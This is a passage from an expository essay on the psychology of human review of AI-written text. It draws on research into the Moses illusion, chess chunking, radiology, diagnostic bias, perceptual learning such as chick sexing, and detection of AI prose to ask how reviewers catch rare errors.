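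The two sides therefore disagree about whether knowledge or fluency usually comes first, but neither found that knowledge eliminates the effect of repetition. Age may also matter. In *Competing cues*, Brashier, Umanath and colleagues (2017) found that older adults relied on their knowledge even when repetition made a false claim feel familiar.

Repetition could mislead a reviewer when an AI system puts the same wrong figure in the summary, the main text and every later draft. Judging whether a claim is true on first reading it may help. The Psychologist describes research in which this helped people resist repeated falsehoods, but only when they knew something about the subject. Rating the truth of obscure claims, such as one about who was the twenty-first US president, gave no protection.

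Missing an error can also damage what a reviewer knows. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found in *Memory and the Moses illusion* that people who overlooked an error were more likely to use it later to answer a general knowledge question, and that prior knowledge didn't prevent this. Experiments may therefore underestimate the illusion, because researchers usually test what participants know after showing them the distorted questions, then leave out the facts they get wrong. If someone knew about Noah but picked up "Moses" from the question, the results would leave out their missed error, which is the kind of failure the experiment is meant to count.

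### Why some conflicts are noticed

All this seems to contradict Richter and colleagues, who found that false statements slowed people down even when they only had to judge spelling.

One difference is how far the false statements were from the truth. Richter and colleagues used blatant falsehoods such as "Soft soap is edible", which readers can't confuse with a similar true statement. "Moses took the animals on the Ark" is almost entirely correct, and its only error is naming Moses instead of Noah, a very similar biblical figure.

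The position of the error matters too. In the spelling experiment, a short statement became false at its last word, just as the participant was judging that word. The Moses question asks about a number and mentions the name in passing, so the reader is looking for something else. AI-written text often mentions details in passing too. For example, a reviewer concerned with penalties may not question the year in "The 2019 contract lets the city cancel the order without penalty".

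The studies also measure different things, a slight delay in one case and an objection in the other. Beucler and colleagues' participants were less confident when they missed errors, which suggests that a conflict can affect readers without making them object. So it is likely that readers do routinely compare text with their knowledge, but that the comparison is rough and often too weak to make a reviewer flag the error.

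### Rare errors are harder to catch

In most of these experiments, errors were far more common than they would be in good AI output. Speckmann and Unkelbach put an error in half of their questions and told participants to expect some. Bottoms and colleagues varied the error rate and found that people caught a larger share of the errors when there were more of them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found a similar effect in visual search, where people are more likely to miss an object that rarely appears.

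Part of the reason may be that people look less carefully when they seldom find anything. But rarity can lower the hit rate even if a reviewer stays equally attentive, because it makes sense to demand stronger evidence before objecting to text that is nearly always right. Signal detection theory shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that a share *p* of statements are wrong, and that a reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The best threshold for objecting is then

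threshold = d'/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/d'

measured in standard deviations above the average suspicion that correct statements arouse. For a reviewer with a d' of 2, this gives:

| Share of statements that are wrong | Errors caught | Correct statements flagged | Errors missed per 1,000 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 79 |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% | 54 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% | 9 |

The reviewer is equally good at telling right from wrong in every row, but catches 84% of errors when half of the statements are wrong and only 10% when one in a hundred is. The more accurate AI system still leaves fewer errors in the finished text, but reviewing its output removes only about one error per 1,000 statements.

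Real reviewers won't follow this formula exactly, and the two kinds of mistake are seldom equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold when 1% of statements are wrong is the same as in the first row. The reviewer would then catch 84% of the errors but also flag about 157 correct statements for every 1,000 statements reviewed. An employer who wants reviewers to catch rare errors therefore has to accept many false alarms or improve the reviewers' sensitivity.

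Test results can also overstate how well someone will review ordinary work. A person who catches 80% of the errors planted in a text full of them may catch far fewer when the AI system is right 99% of the time. A test with rare errors would be more realistic, but it would need a lot of text to include enough of them. An office could also plant errors in everyday work to keep reviewers alert, but it would have to point them out afterwards, since people may otherwise remember the errors they missed as facts.

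## What experts store and how it exposes errors

Experts catch more errors in their own field than other people do, though they still miss some. They also know more facts, but studies of chess players and doctors suggest that much of their advantage comes from stored patterns of what a normal case looks like, which help them notice where a new case differs.

### What chess masters remember

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied what separates chess masters from weaker players. Masters thought of good moves sooner, though they didn't consider more moves. They could also look at an unfamiliar position for five seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly.

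Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. In positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters put the pieces on random squares, all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions. The master's advantage also disappeared, so it did not come simply from a better memory.

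Chase and Simon explained the result with chunks, familiar patterns that a person stores and recognizes as one unit, such as a castled king behind its row of pawns. If short-term memory holds about five items, a beginner who stores each piece separately can remember about five pieces, while a master who stores them in groups of four or five can remember 20 or more.

The master in the experiment complained about positions that looked "unreasonable", some of which came from games between weaker players. The master had expectations about how pieces should stand and noticed when a position didn't meet them, which is close to what a reviewer does. But knowing the particular game hardly helped. In a follow-up test with nine positions from published games, the master recognized four of the games within a second and placed 83% of the pieces correctly in those positions, compared with 79% in the others.

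The usual estimate is that a chess master knows about 50,000 chunks. Gobet explains in *Chunks* that Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin reached this figure with computer simulations and mathematical extrapolation. The estimate also depends on whether the same pattern in another part of the board counts as a new chunk. It probably does, because players recall a position less well after experimenters flip it into its mirror image.

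Fernand Gobet and Simon later revised the theory. In 1996 they combined the results of many experiments and found that experts do remember random boards slightly better than novices, as the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes. A random board still contains a few familiar patterns by chance, which experts can use. Later work also found that masters' chunks could be much larger than Chase and Simon had thought, with up to 15 pieces when players rebuilt positions on a computer. Gobet and Simon proposed that masters also store templates, which are much like schemas for types of position, with a fixed core and slots for details that vary from game to game.

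Chess masters acquire their chunks over years of playing and studying the game, and the same years also teach them which moves work. A large memory therefore comes with expertise, but the experiments don't show that memorizing 50,000 items is the whole cause of it, or that drilling positions would produce a master.

Drilling does produce some chunks. *In search of templates* describes two people who knew almost nothing about chess and practised memorizing positions for 15 sessions. Over the sessions, they remembered more pieces, in larger chunks. But the study measured their memory for positions, and someone who can reproduce a position may still not recognize that a move in it is a blunder.

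### How expectations expose errors

Radiology is a better test of error detection than chess memory, because radiologists look for things that are wrong. *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2017) reviews several theories of how they find them. According to one, the global-focal search model, a radiologist first gets an overall impression of the scan and compares it with schemas of normal and abnormal scans. Anything that departs from the schemas attracts attention, and the radiologist looks at it directly. The radiologist may then return to the overall view and repeat the process until satisfied.

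Eye-tracking studies fit this account. *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance* reports that experts reading mammograms and CT scans tend to look at an abnormality within half a second to two seconds. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* reports that novices rest their eyes on about 2,800 points per ten recordings, compared with about 1,400 for experts. Sheridan and Reingold report that experts examine only 15% to 20% of an image with their central vision. But efficient searching doesn't prove that experts noticed something odd in their peripheral vision, because they may just know where abnormalities usually occur.

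Experiments with brief exposures rule out that explanation, because the viewer has no time to search. Expert radiologists detected 70% of abnormalities in chest films seen for only a fifth of a second, but viewing films this briefly also produces many false alarms. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) gives a sensitivity (d') of 1.0 for chest films seen this briefly, compared with 2.5 for films that radiologists could examine freely. With a d' of 1.0, someone who catches 70% of abnormal films also flags about 32% of normal ones. With a d' of 2.5, the false-alarm rate at the same detection rate would be only about 2%. The first impression is useful, but most of an expert's accuracy comes from the examination that follows.

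Experts can also sense that something is wrong without knowing where. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018), 23 radiologists and breast physicians saw 200 mammograms for half a second each and scored them. A typical participant's score for a randomly chosen cancerous mammogram was higher than for a randomly chosen normal one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was about 56% for mammograms from women who later developed cancer but showed no visible sign of it yet. In an earlier experiment that Brennan and colleagues describe, radiologists who correctly sensed that something was wrong did no better than chance at locating it.

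A reviewer might similarly sense that a document is off, which could be a reason to read it more carefully but not to reject it. However, a radiologist can see a whole image at once, while a reader takes in text one sentence at a time, so these results don't show how much an expert could learn from a glance at an AI-written report.

One experiment counts against the idea that the first glimpse guides the search. Participants saw a scan for a quarter of a second and then searched it through a small window that moved with their eyes. The preview didn't make experts or novices more accurate, and in some cases they did worse with it. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that experts need the overall view throughout the search, for example to compare a suspicious spot with the tissue around it. In another experiment, radiologists were more accurate when they saw the full image than when they saw six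 separate sections. If the same is true of text, software that presents an AI system's claims one at a time for approval could make an expert a worse reviewer.

Whether an image stands out depends on what the viewer knows. Schill, Wolfe and Brady (2021), in *Relationships between expertise and distinctiveness*, showed people a series of mammograms, repeating some of them, and asked after each whether they had seen it before. Radiologists remembered mammograms with a visible lesion better than normal ones, but had no such advantage for images of a patient's other, healthy-looking breast. Schill and colleagues attribute the advantage to distinctiveness, since a few white specks make an image unusual only to someone who knows they matter.

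This knowledge is also narrow. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a picture, and learning to read chest films doesn't directly carry over to mammograms. A reviewer's expertise may likewise be limited to one specialty, which matters because an AI system can easily produce a document that covers several.

Schemas can also expose omissions, like the missing chargers in the bus briefing. The radiology experiments test this less well, because they mostly ask people to find a lesion that is present.

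### Knowledge or caution?

Experts might catch more errors because they know more or because they are more careful. Researchers led by Sílvia Mamede have tried to separate these two explanations by studying how doctors resist misleading information.

In the most informative of these trials, Mamede, De Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, worked with 91 second-year residents (doctors in specialist training) at eight Brazilian hospitals. Availability bias is the tendency to favour a diagnosis because it comes to mind easily, for example because the doctor saw a case of it recently. The trial had three steps:

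1. Each resident practised on written cases of diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. They compared similar diseases by listing which findings supported each diagnosis, which counted against it and which should have been present, and then got feedback.
2. A week later, the experimenters exposed the residents to cases meant to make them think of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis.
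3. All the residents then diagnosed six new cases. Three looked like inflammatory bowel disease and three like hepatitis, but none of them was.

The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| | Had practised on diseases of that type | Had practised on the other type |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that resembled the recently seen disease | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Other cases | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The first row shows a clear benefit from practice. Greater caution is unlikely to explain it, because every resident had done the same kind of exercise, only on different diseases. If the exercise had only taught caution, it should have helped with both types. The difference in the second row is small enough to be chance, so the practice protected residents against a misleading cue without improving their diagnosis in general. Even the protected residents scored only 0.40 on these difficult cases, and they would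 presumably need separate practice for chest pain or breathlessness.

The exercise also gave residents a way to notice missing findings, since they had to list the ones that should have been there. But the trial didn't test this step separately, so it isn't clear how much it contributed.

*Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) measured what doctors already knew instead of teaching them. Sixty-two Dutch medical residents first judged whether suggested diagnoses were likely to be correct, a task much like reviewing an AI system's diagnosis. They then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled diseases they had just seen. Finally, they saw the name of a disease followed by 24 findings, one at a time, and had at most two seconds to decide whether each belonged to the disease. The researchers counted only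 the answers about discriminating features, the findings that separate a disease from others that look like it.

Residents who did worse on this knowledge test gave the misleading diagnosis in an average of 0.97 of the four cases, compared with 0.35 for those who did better. The two groups had almost the same amount of clinical experience. Both spent about 79 seconds on each of these cases, so more thinking time can't explain the difference. The test measured recognition, so residents didn't have to list findings from memory, but they had to know very quickly whether a finding fitted.

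Unlike the Brazilian trial, this second study didn't assign its residents to know more or less, so the group that knew more may have differed in other ways, such as general ability. But the two groups made similar numbers of these errors in cases that didn't resemble the diseases they had just seen, which makes a general difference less likely.

Knowledge of discriminating features also seems to protect against anchoring, or sticking to an early diagnosis despite later evidence against it. Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024), in *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, tested 68 residents' knowledge a week before giving them six cases, three of which contained a striking but misleading detail. Residents slowed down and felt less confident when this detail was present, so they apparently sensed a difficulty. Those with more knowledge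 were better at resisting the misleading detail, though they were no slower and no less confident.

People with less training may not slow down at all. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave similar cases to 58 medical students. A misleading detail at the beginning of a case cut their average score from 0.27 to 0.11, and they spent less time per word than when it was absent. They had been told to work quickly, which may have made this worse. An AI-written report that opens with a confident but wrong conclusion might have the same effect on an inexperienced reader.

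These experiments suggest that telling reviewers to be careful is a poor substitute for teaching them what separates a correct answer from a similar wrong one. Reviewers can use much less than a textbook contains, because many facts about a disease are equally true of the diseases it resembles.

### Knowing which errors are common

Auditors can't check every transaction in a company's accounts, so they have to decide where errors are most likely. In 1990 Robert Libby and David Frederick found that when auditors had to explain an unexpected figure, experienced ones suggested more of the errors that are common in practice. But in 1991 Alison Ashton found that auditors' years of experience did little to explain how accurately they knew the frequency of different errors. Auditors may see too few errors of each kind to learn how common each kind is. Neither study measured how many errors auditors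 would catch.

Such knowledge could help a reviewer choose which claims to check. Suppose an AI-written report contains 100 claims, 20 of which are citations. Four of the citations and two of the other 80 claims are wrong. A reviewer with time to check 20 claims would find an average of 1.2 errors by choosing at random, but would find all four false citations by checking every citation.

Knowing which types of claim the system tends to get wrong helps the reviewer choose what to check, but it doesn't make a false citation easier to tell from a real one. In signal detection theory terms, the reviewer learns where to lower the threshold for suspicion, while sensitivity within each type of claim stays the same. This knowledge can also go out of date. If the developer fixes the citations in the next version, a reviewer who still spends all their time on citations will find nothing and miss both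 remaining errors.

### When expectations hide errors

Expectations can also direct attention away from an error. In an experiment by Trafton Drew and colleagues (2013), 24 experienced radiologists searched CT scans of lungs for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The experimenters had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last scan. Twenty didn't report it, and 12 of those had looked straight at it, as *Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts.

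The radiologists were looking for small bright nodules, and the gorilla was large and dark. Psychologists call such misses inattentional blindness, the failure to see something unexpected while concentrating on something else. Researchers have run similar tests with findings that matter to the patient, such as a large breast mass (*Inattentional blindness in medicine*). A reviewer who reads an AI-written contract only to check the prices might miss a dangerous clause in the same way.

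It isn't clear whether experts are more prone to inattentional blindness than novices. None of the novices in Drew's experiment saw the gorilla, so the radiologists did slightly better. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* also describes a study in which only 34 of 699 people noticed a gorilla in a chest film, and experience made little difference. However, *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* presents evidence that expertise can make the problem worse. Either way, expertise doesn't seem to protect against it reliably.

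Familiar patterns can also keep experts from looking for something better. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave strong chess players a position with two ways to win, one familiar and one shorter but less familiar. Players who had found the familiar win said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the win they already had. In related experiments, a familiar solution made experts perform like players about three standard deviations weaker, though the best players were the least affected.

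This is a reason for reviewers to think about the problem before reading the AI system's answer. A programmer who reads a familiar-looking solution first may check whether it works and never notice that a simpler one exists. But the chess experiments didn't test whether thinking first helps, and it may not always, because a player can come up with the familiar solution on their own.

Expert reviewers can also miss errors without any gorilla or trick position. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* papers with nine major planted errors each. The reviewers reported an average of 2.6 of the nine errors (29%) in the first paper, and training raised this only slightly. Some may have noticed more than they reported, since a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list the other seven. But reviewers who didn't recommend rejection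 reported fewer errors than those who did, so stopping after finding a fatal flaw can't explain all the misses.

### What experts could offload

Experts probably don't need to memorize exact values. A doctor who finds a potassium level suspicious can look up the normal range, and a chess master gains almost nothing from remembering which game a position came from. Reviewers probably don't need to memorize how often different errors occur either. An office that logs its AI system's mistakes will have more accurate figures than any one reviewer could remember, and can update them when the system changes.

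It is harder to say whether doctors need to memorize discriminating features, the findings that separate one disease from another. A doctor unsure which of two diseases a patient has could look up these findings in a table, and software could display the table beside every AI-written diagnosis. But the residents in Mamede's experiments worked from memory, so the results don't show whether a table would protect doctors as well as memorized knowledge does. A doctor with a table would still need to recognize the findings in the patient and realize that they matter.

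Experts can't easily rely on references for their sense of what a normal case looks like, because a mismatch with that sense often prompts them to look something up. They don't need to put this knowledge into words or recall any particular case that contributed to it, but it has to be available within seconds, while they are looking at the work.

None of these experiments took exact facts away from experts while leaving the patterns in place, so the division between the two is an inference. The division is also easier to make for people who are already experts. A radiologist with 20 years of experience can let a computer measure a nodule, but a trainee who never measures one may not develop the same sense of which nodules are unusually large.

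## Learning to see the difference with few facts

Experts usually need years to learn what a normal case looks like, but training can sometimes teach part of that skill in less than an hour. Psychologists call this perceptual learning, which means getting better at picking out the relevant features through practice or instruction. If it works for AI errors, reviewers could learn to notice some of them without first learning much about the subject.

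### What perceptual learning is

The psychologist Eleanor Gibson, who developed the theory of perceptual learning, thought that the information is available to the senses from the start and that people learn to detect it. For example, a novice wine taster can only tell red from white, while an expert can tell a Bordeaux from a Californian blend of the same grapes. The same chemicals reach the novice's tongue, but the novice hasn't learned to taste the difference. In *Learning to Perceive or Perceiving to Learn?*, Adolph and Kretch contrast Gibson's theory with an older view that the senses supply little information and learning fills in the rest.

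Gibson's 1969 account of the theory drew on research into how children learn to read. A child learning the alphabet has to notice whether a letter has straight lines, curves or symmetry, and ignore its colour and thickness. Gibson called the features that separate one kind of thing from another "distinctive features", which are much the same as diagnostic cues.

This is different from memorizing statements. A student may know that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, but not notice that a problem contains such a triangle. Kellman, Massey and colleagues (2008) use this example in *Perceptual learning and the technology of expertise* to argue that facts help only people who recognize when the facts apply. They also distinguish perceptual learning from rote drill, where the same items keep coming back and a student can memorize the answers. In perceptual learning, each example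 should ideally be new, so the student has to learn what the examples have in common.

### One minute of instruction

Egg producers want to remove male chicks soon after hatching, because they cost money to feed and will never lay eggs. But the sexes look almost identical, and obvious signs such as the rooster's comb take about a month to appear. In the 1920s, people in Japan discovered how to tell them apart by a pinhead-sized bump, called the bead, inside the opening under the tail. Professional chick sexers look at it for about half a second and can sort 1,000 chicks an hour.

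The psychologist Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to tell male chicks from female ones in a published set of 18 pictures. Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the part of each picture that mattered. When they compared the circled areas, they saw that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or curved inwards in females.

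Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tested whether this cue would help beginners. They asked 36 inexperienced students and faculty members to judge the sex of the chick in each picture. About half then spent a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and that it is round like a ball or watermelon in males and pointed or flat in females. Everyone judged the same pictures again in a different order. Five professional sexers also judged the pictures.

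| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners who read the instructions | 60.5% correct | 84% correct |
| Beginners who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | |

Half of the pictures showed males, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. For people who favor neither answer, 60.5% accuracy corresponds to a sensitivity (d') of about 0.5, 84% to about 2.0, and the professionals' 72% to about 1.2.

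The instructions also made the beginners' mistakes more like the professionals'. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between the two groups' scores rose from 0.21 to 0.82, so after instruction both groups tended to find the same pictures difficult. This suggests the professionals relied on much the same cue as the one the instructions taught. Some of them described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none remembered seeing a simple diagram of the difference during training.

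### What the beginners still couldn't do

The beginners were not ready to work in a hatchery. Professionals handle live chicks and can press on the bead to change its shape, which they couldn't do with still pictures. In one picture, the camera angle made a female's bead seem to bulge, and all five professionals got it wrong. Five professionals is also a small sample, and four of them had retired.

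The pictures were also unusually hard, because they came from a study of rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted each picture by how common its type was, the expected scores rose to 84.1% for the professionals and 89.8% for the instructed beginners. But professionals are more than 98% accurate at work.

The difference between 90% and 98% accuracy matters a great deal in this job. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers one cent for each chick they sexed correctly and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. On 1,000 chicks, someone who was 95% accurate would have earned $9.50 and owed $17.50.

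The sexers estimated that they took an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy. They generally reached their best accuracy, about 99.4%, within a year, but learning all the rare types took several years more. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types could speed this up, since learners wouldn't have to wait for each type to turn up. Reviewers may need an album of rare errors even more. A sexer who handles a million chicks a year will see a one-in-10,000 type about 100 times, whereas a reviewer who reads 5,000 AI-written reports a year will see an equally rare error about once every two years.

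The beginners could do without experience because Carlson, who had it, knew where to look, and the psychologists worked out how to describe what was there. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, argues that people learn such cues only when something draws their attention to them, and points out that people had farmed poultry for thousands of years before anyone found this one. Birdwatchers, for example, can learn from a guidebook that a willow tit has a distinct wing patch and the almost identical marsh tit doesn't.

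Reviewers could learn similar cues for some AI errors. For example, they could learn to ask what else differs between the groups whenever a causal claim follows a comparison, like the claim about ridership in the bus briefing. This habit could catch the same type of error in reports on schools or medicines. But no cue of this kind will expose an invented article or a fuel figure that is 20% too high, because these errors lack a visible difference like the one between male and female chicks.

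### Learning from many quick examples

Experts can't always say which cue they use. Kellman and colleagues therefore teach people with perceptual learning modules, computer exercises made up of many short classification tasks. A typical module works like this:

1. The learner sees an example and chooses its category, or a match for it, from several options.
2. The program immediately shows whether the choice was right and, if it was wrong, gives the correct answer.
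3. The next example is usually new and differs in irrelevant ways, so the learner can't rely on memory or on accidental features.
4. Once the learner is fast and accurate on one category, the program drops it and concentrates on the others.

In one experiment, 76 seventh-grade students learned to distinguish two types of fraction problem. One type is finding the total number of mice if 70 mice are 5/7 of them, and the other is finding 5/7 of 70 mice. Students often complain that the two problems are the same. All the students took 16 lessons on fractions, and two of the three groups also used a module in which they matched problems to diagrams and calculations but didn't have to solve them.

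The module that mixed simple and harder fractions from the start gave the most lasting results. The group that used it improved from 28% to 57% on open-ended word problems and still scored 55% nine weeks later. The other module group, which practised simple fractions first, also reached 57% but then fell to 48%. The group that had only the lessons rose from 26% to 44%, then fell to 40%. The module groups had extra practice, which could explain some of their advantage over the lessons-only group but is less likely to explain the later gap between the two module groups.

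Other results for school mathematics are mixed. Massey, Porter and colleagues (2016), in *Efficacy Study of Perceptual Learning Technology in Mathematics Education*, found benefits on a combined test a year after the training ended. Their modules on measuring length and area worked consistently, but those on fractions did not.

In an algebra module that comes closer to reviewing, learners see an equation and choose which of four others validly follows from it, so they have to reject three wrong ones. Bufford, Mettler and colleagues (2014) found that people who had used such a module were better at taking in equations 24 hours later. The benefit was clear for people who had been weak at algebra and negligible for those already good at it.

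Experienced people can still benefit from training in other tasks. Kellman and colleagues describe a study in which an hour of training let novices read aircraft displays as quickly and accurately as pilots with an average of 1,000 flying hours. The same training cut experienced pilots' response times by 60%. The novices learned only to read the displays, not to fly.

### Training the eye in medicine

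In *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues (2023) trained 20 undergraduates with no medical background for about 45 minutes to sort microscope images of skin into normal tissue and four types of disease. The students then saw images for half a second each and judged whether they were normal. Their average sensitivity (d') was 1.06, equivalent to about 70% correct for someone with no bias towards either answer. They did about as well on images they had never seen before, so they hadn't just memorized the pictures.

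The students were much worse at naming the disease. When they correctly called an image abnormal, they identified which of the four types it was only 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A reviewer with this kind of training might likewise notice that something is wrong but need an expert to say what. The experiment had no untrained group, so it doesn't show how much of the students' success came from the training.

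Students who needed fewer examples to learn what normal tissue looks like were better at detecting abnormal images when they felt sure of their answers. There was no such link with how quickly they learned the diseases. This fits the idea that people spot errors more easily when they know what normal looks like, though the faster learners may just have been better at the task overall. The result suggests that training for reviewers should include plenty of correct AI output as well as errors.

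In a trial with 45 eye doctors in training, Xie, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual cueing and adaptive learning for teaching thyroid eye disease diagnostic assessment*, compared marked cues with practice. All the doctors first studied the diagnostic criteria for 30 minutes. For the next 45 minutes, one group reviewed ordinary cases, another reviewed images with the important signs marked, and a third practised on cases that the program chose according to their mistakes. They then had to judge both how active and how severe the disease was in new cases:

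| | Both judgments correct, immediately | Both correct, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Marked images | 66.0% | 52.7% |
| Adaptive practice | 66.0% | 54.0% |

Both methods beat ordinary case review, but every group lost at least ten percentage points in two weeks. The doctors had learned the criteria beforehand, so the trial shows that perceptual training can add to factual knowledge, but not that the training can replace that knowledge. The same is true of the fractions experiment, and Kellman and colleagues say they want to supplement facts and procedures.

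### When intuition is trustworthy

Practice doesn't always produce a reliable eye. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein had studied people whose intuitions worked well, such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein tried to work out where they disagreed and found that they mostly didn't. They adopted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is just recognition, in which a cue brings stored information to mind. They concluded that such intuition is trustworthy only under two conditions:

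- The environment has to be regular enough to provide valid cues.
- People need enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses who care for newborns can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases, identified the cues the nurses were using, and used those cues to train new nurses. Some of the cues were the opposite of the signs in adults. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because share prices already reflect any useful public information.

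Chick sexing shows why feedback matters. A farmer had to wait weeks to learn whether a guess was right, which may help explain why the cue took so long to discover. Trainees at a sexing school had experts to check their work, and professionals could settle a disagreement by cutting the chick open.

Kahneman and Klein stress that confidence is not a substitute for meeting these conditions. People can't reliably tell whether their own intuitions come from skill. Expertise can also be uneven. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting signs of fraud, and may not know where the skill ends.

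### Do AI errors meet the conditions?

Some AI errors are regular enough for reviewers to learn, but developers release new models every few months, and a cue based on one model's usual errors may not work for the next. Biederman and Shiffrar give a rule for telling seven tanks apart: those with a completely rounded turret at the back belong to the Warsaw Pact, and the rest to NATO. The rule works for all seven, but a new tank could be an exception. Cues from the subject itself should last longer, because a fact such as electric buses needing chargers stays true whichever model writes the briefing.

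Reviewers often get poor feedback as well. A reviewer who flags a correct figure will find out when somebody checks it, but one who approves a wrong figure may never hear about it. Reviewers can therefore learn to raise fewer false alarms without learning to miss fewer errors. The quality of feedback depends on the work. A programmer can run code and see it fail within seconds, while an official who approves a 20-year forecast may retire before anyone knows whether it was right.

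Misleading feedback is worse than no feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early-twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor was infecting them by feeling each patient's tongue without washing in between. Reviewers could mislead themselves in a milder way by asking an AI system to confirm its own doubtful claims. If it confidently repeats its mistakes, they will learn to distrust their correct suspicions.

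Planted errors can give reviewers the missing feedback if the employer points them out straight away, but only for the kinds of error the employer thought to plant.

### Recognizing AI-written text

People can learn to recognize AI-written text very well. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested whether people could tell if short non-fiction articles were written by a person or an AI system. In the first set of 60 articles, four people who didn't use chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI-written ones but also wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Five people who often used chatbots for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged only 3%. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of all 300 articles.

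The experienced group had no special training. Their most common clue was words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and their second most common was predictable sentence structures. The inexperienced group also looked at vocabulary, but treated any fancy word as a sign of AI.

The frequent users probably learned these clues by using chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot for a text knows that an AI system wrote it, so every reply is a correctly labelled example of AI writing. But the replies aren't labelled to show which statements are false, so frequent use may teach people little about AI errors.

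Russell and colleagues didn't examine factual accuracy, and knowing who wrote a text is of little use to a reviewer, who already knows an AI system wrote it. An article's style, such as heavy use of "crucial" and "testament", doesn't establish whether its facts are correct.

The study shows that learned cues can fail when the model changes. One of the five experts had caught between 87% and 100% of AI-written articles in the first three sets, but caught only 17% of those from a newer model, OpenAI's o1-pro, having taken contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. The other four still caught at least 90%. All the models in the study date from 2024, so the experts might do better or worse with current ones.

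### Training people to spot the errors themselves

None of these experiments trained people to find errors in AI-written text. The closest is the trial with Brazilian medical residents, where comparing similar diseases helped them resist a misleading diagnosis, but only for the type of disease they had practised on.

A module for reviewers could follow the same principles by showing learners hundreds of short passages, some with a sound causal argument and some with a faulty one, on subjects from transport to nutrition. Learners would say whether each argument holds and immediately find out whether they were right. The faulty passages should closely resemble the sound ones, so that learners can't tell them apart by length or tone.

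A fair test would use complete documents on new subjects, with far fewer errors than in training, and count false alarms as well as errors caught. It would also need a comparison group that spent the same time studying the subject, to show whether reviewers' time is better spent practicing with examples or learning more facts. Because a training module can accidentally teach one model's habits, some of the test documents should come from a model released after the training.

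## Looking things up instead of knowing them

People can get by with fewer facts by training their eye, but far more often they use a search engine. If an official can find a bus's fuel consumption in seconds, memorizing it seems like wasted effort, as does memorizing most of the facts that schools and professions make people learn.

### The argument for offloading recall

In a sensible version of this argument, reviewers can look up facts in references, but they still need to understand the field's main concepts, know how to check claims, and do so routinely.

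People often miss errors that contradict facts they know. A reviewer who looks up every figure doesn't have to recall the right fact. References are also more exact than memory and can be more current. A doctor who memorized a dose as a student may not know that the recommendation has changed.

*The extended hollowed mind*, a paper on AI in education, accepts part of this argument. It says that leaving retrieval to a machine is often a rational trade-off, but does not extend this view to integrative reasoning, such as combining evidence into an argument.

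People have long memorized some knowledge and stored the rest elsewhere. In *What kinds of learning will be valuable*, Matuschak describes how scholars came to rely on personal libraries and then on the Internet, and expects AI to shift the division again. But Matuschak adds that surprise depends on prior knowledge. An experienced musician can enjoy a jazz performance's departure from the expected harmony, while a novice may hear only confusing noise. The novice could look up the harmony afterwards, but wouldn't know to do so without having noticed the departure.

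### Otto's notebook

Some philosophers would say a good reference can be part of a person's memory. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because he uses his notebook the way Inga uses her memory.

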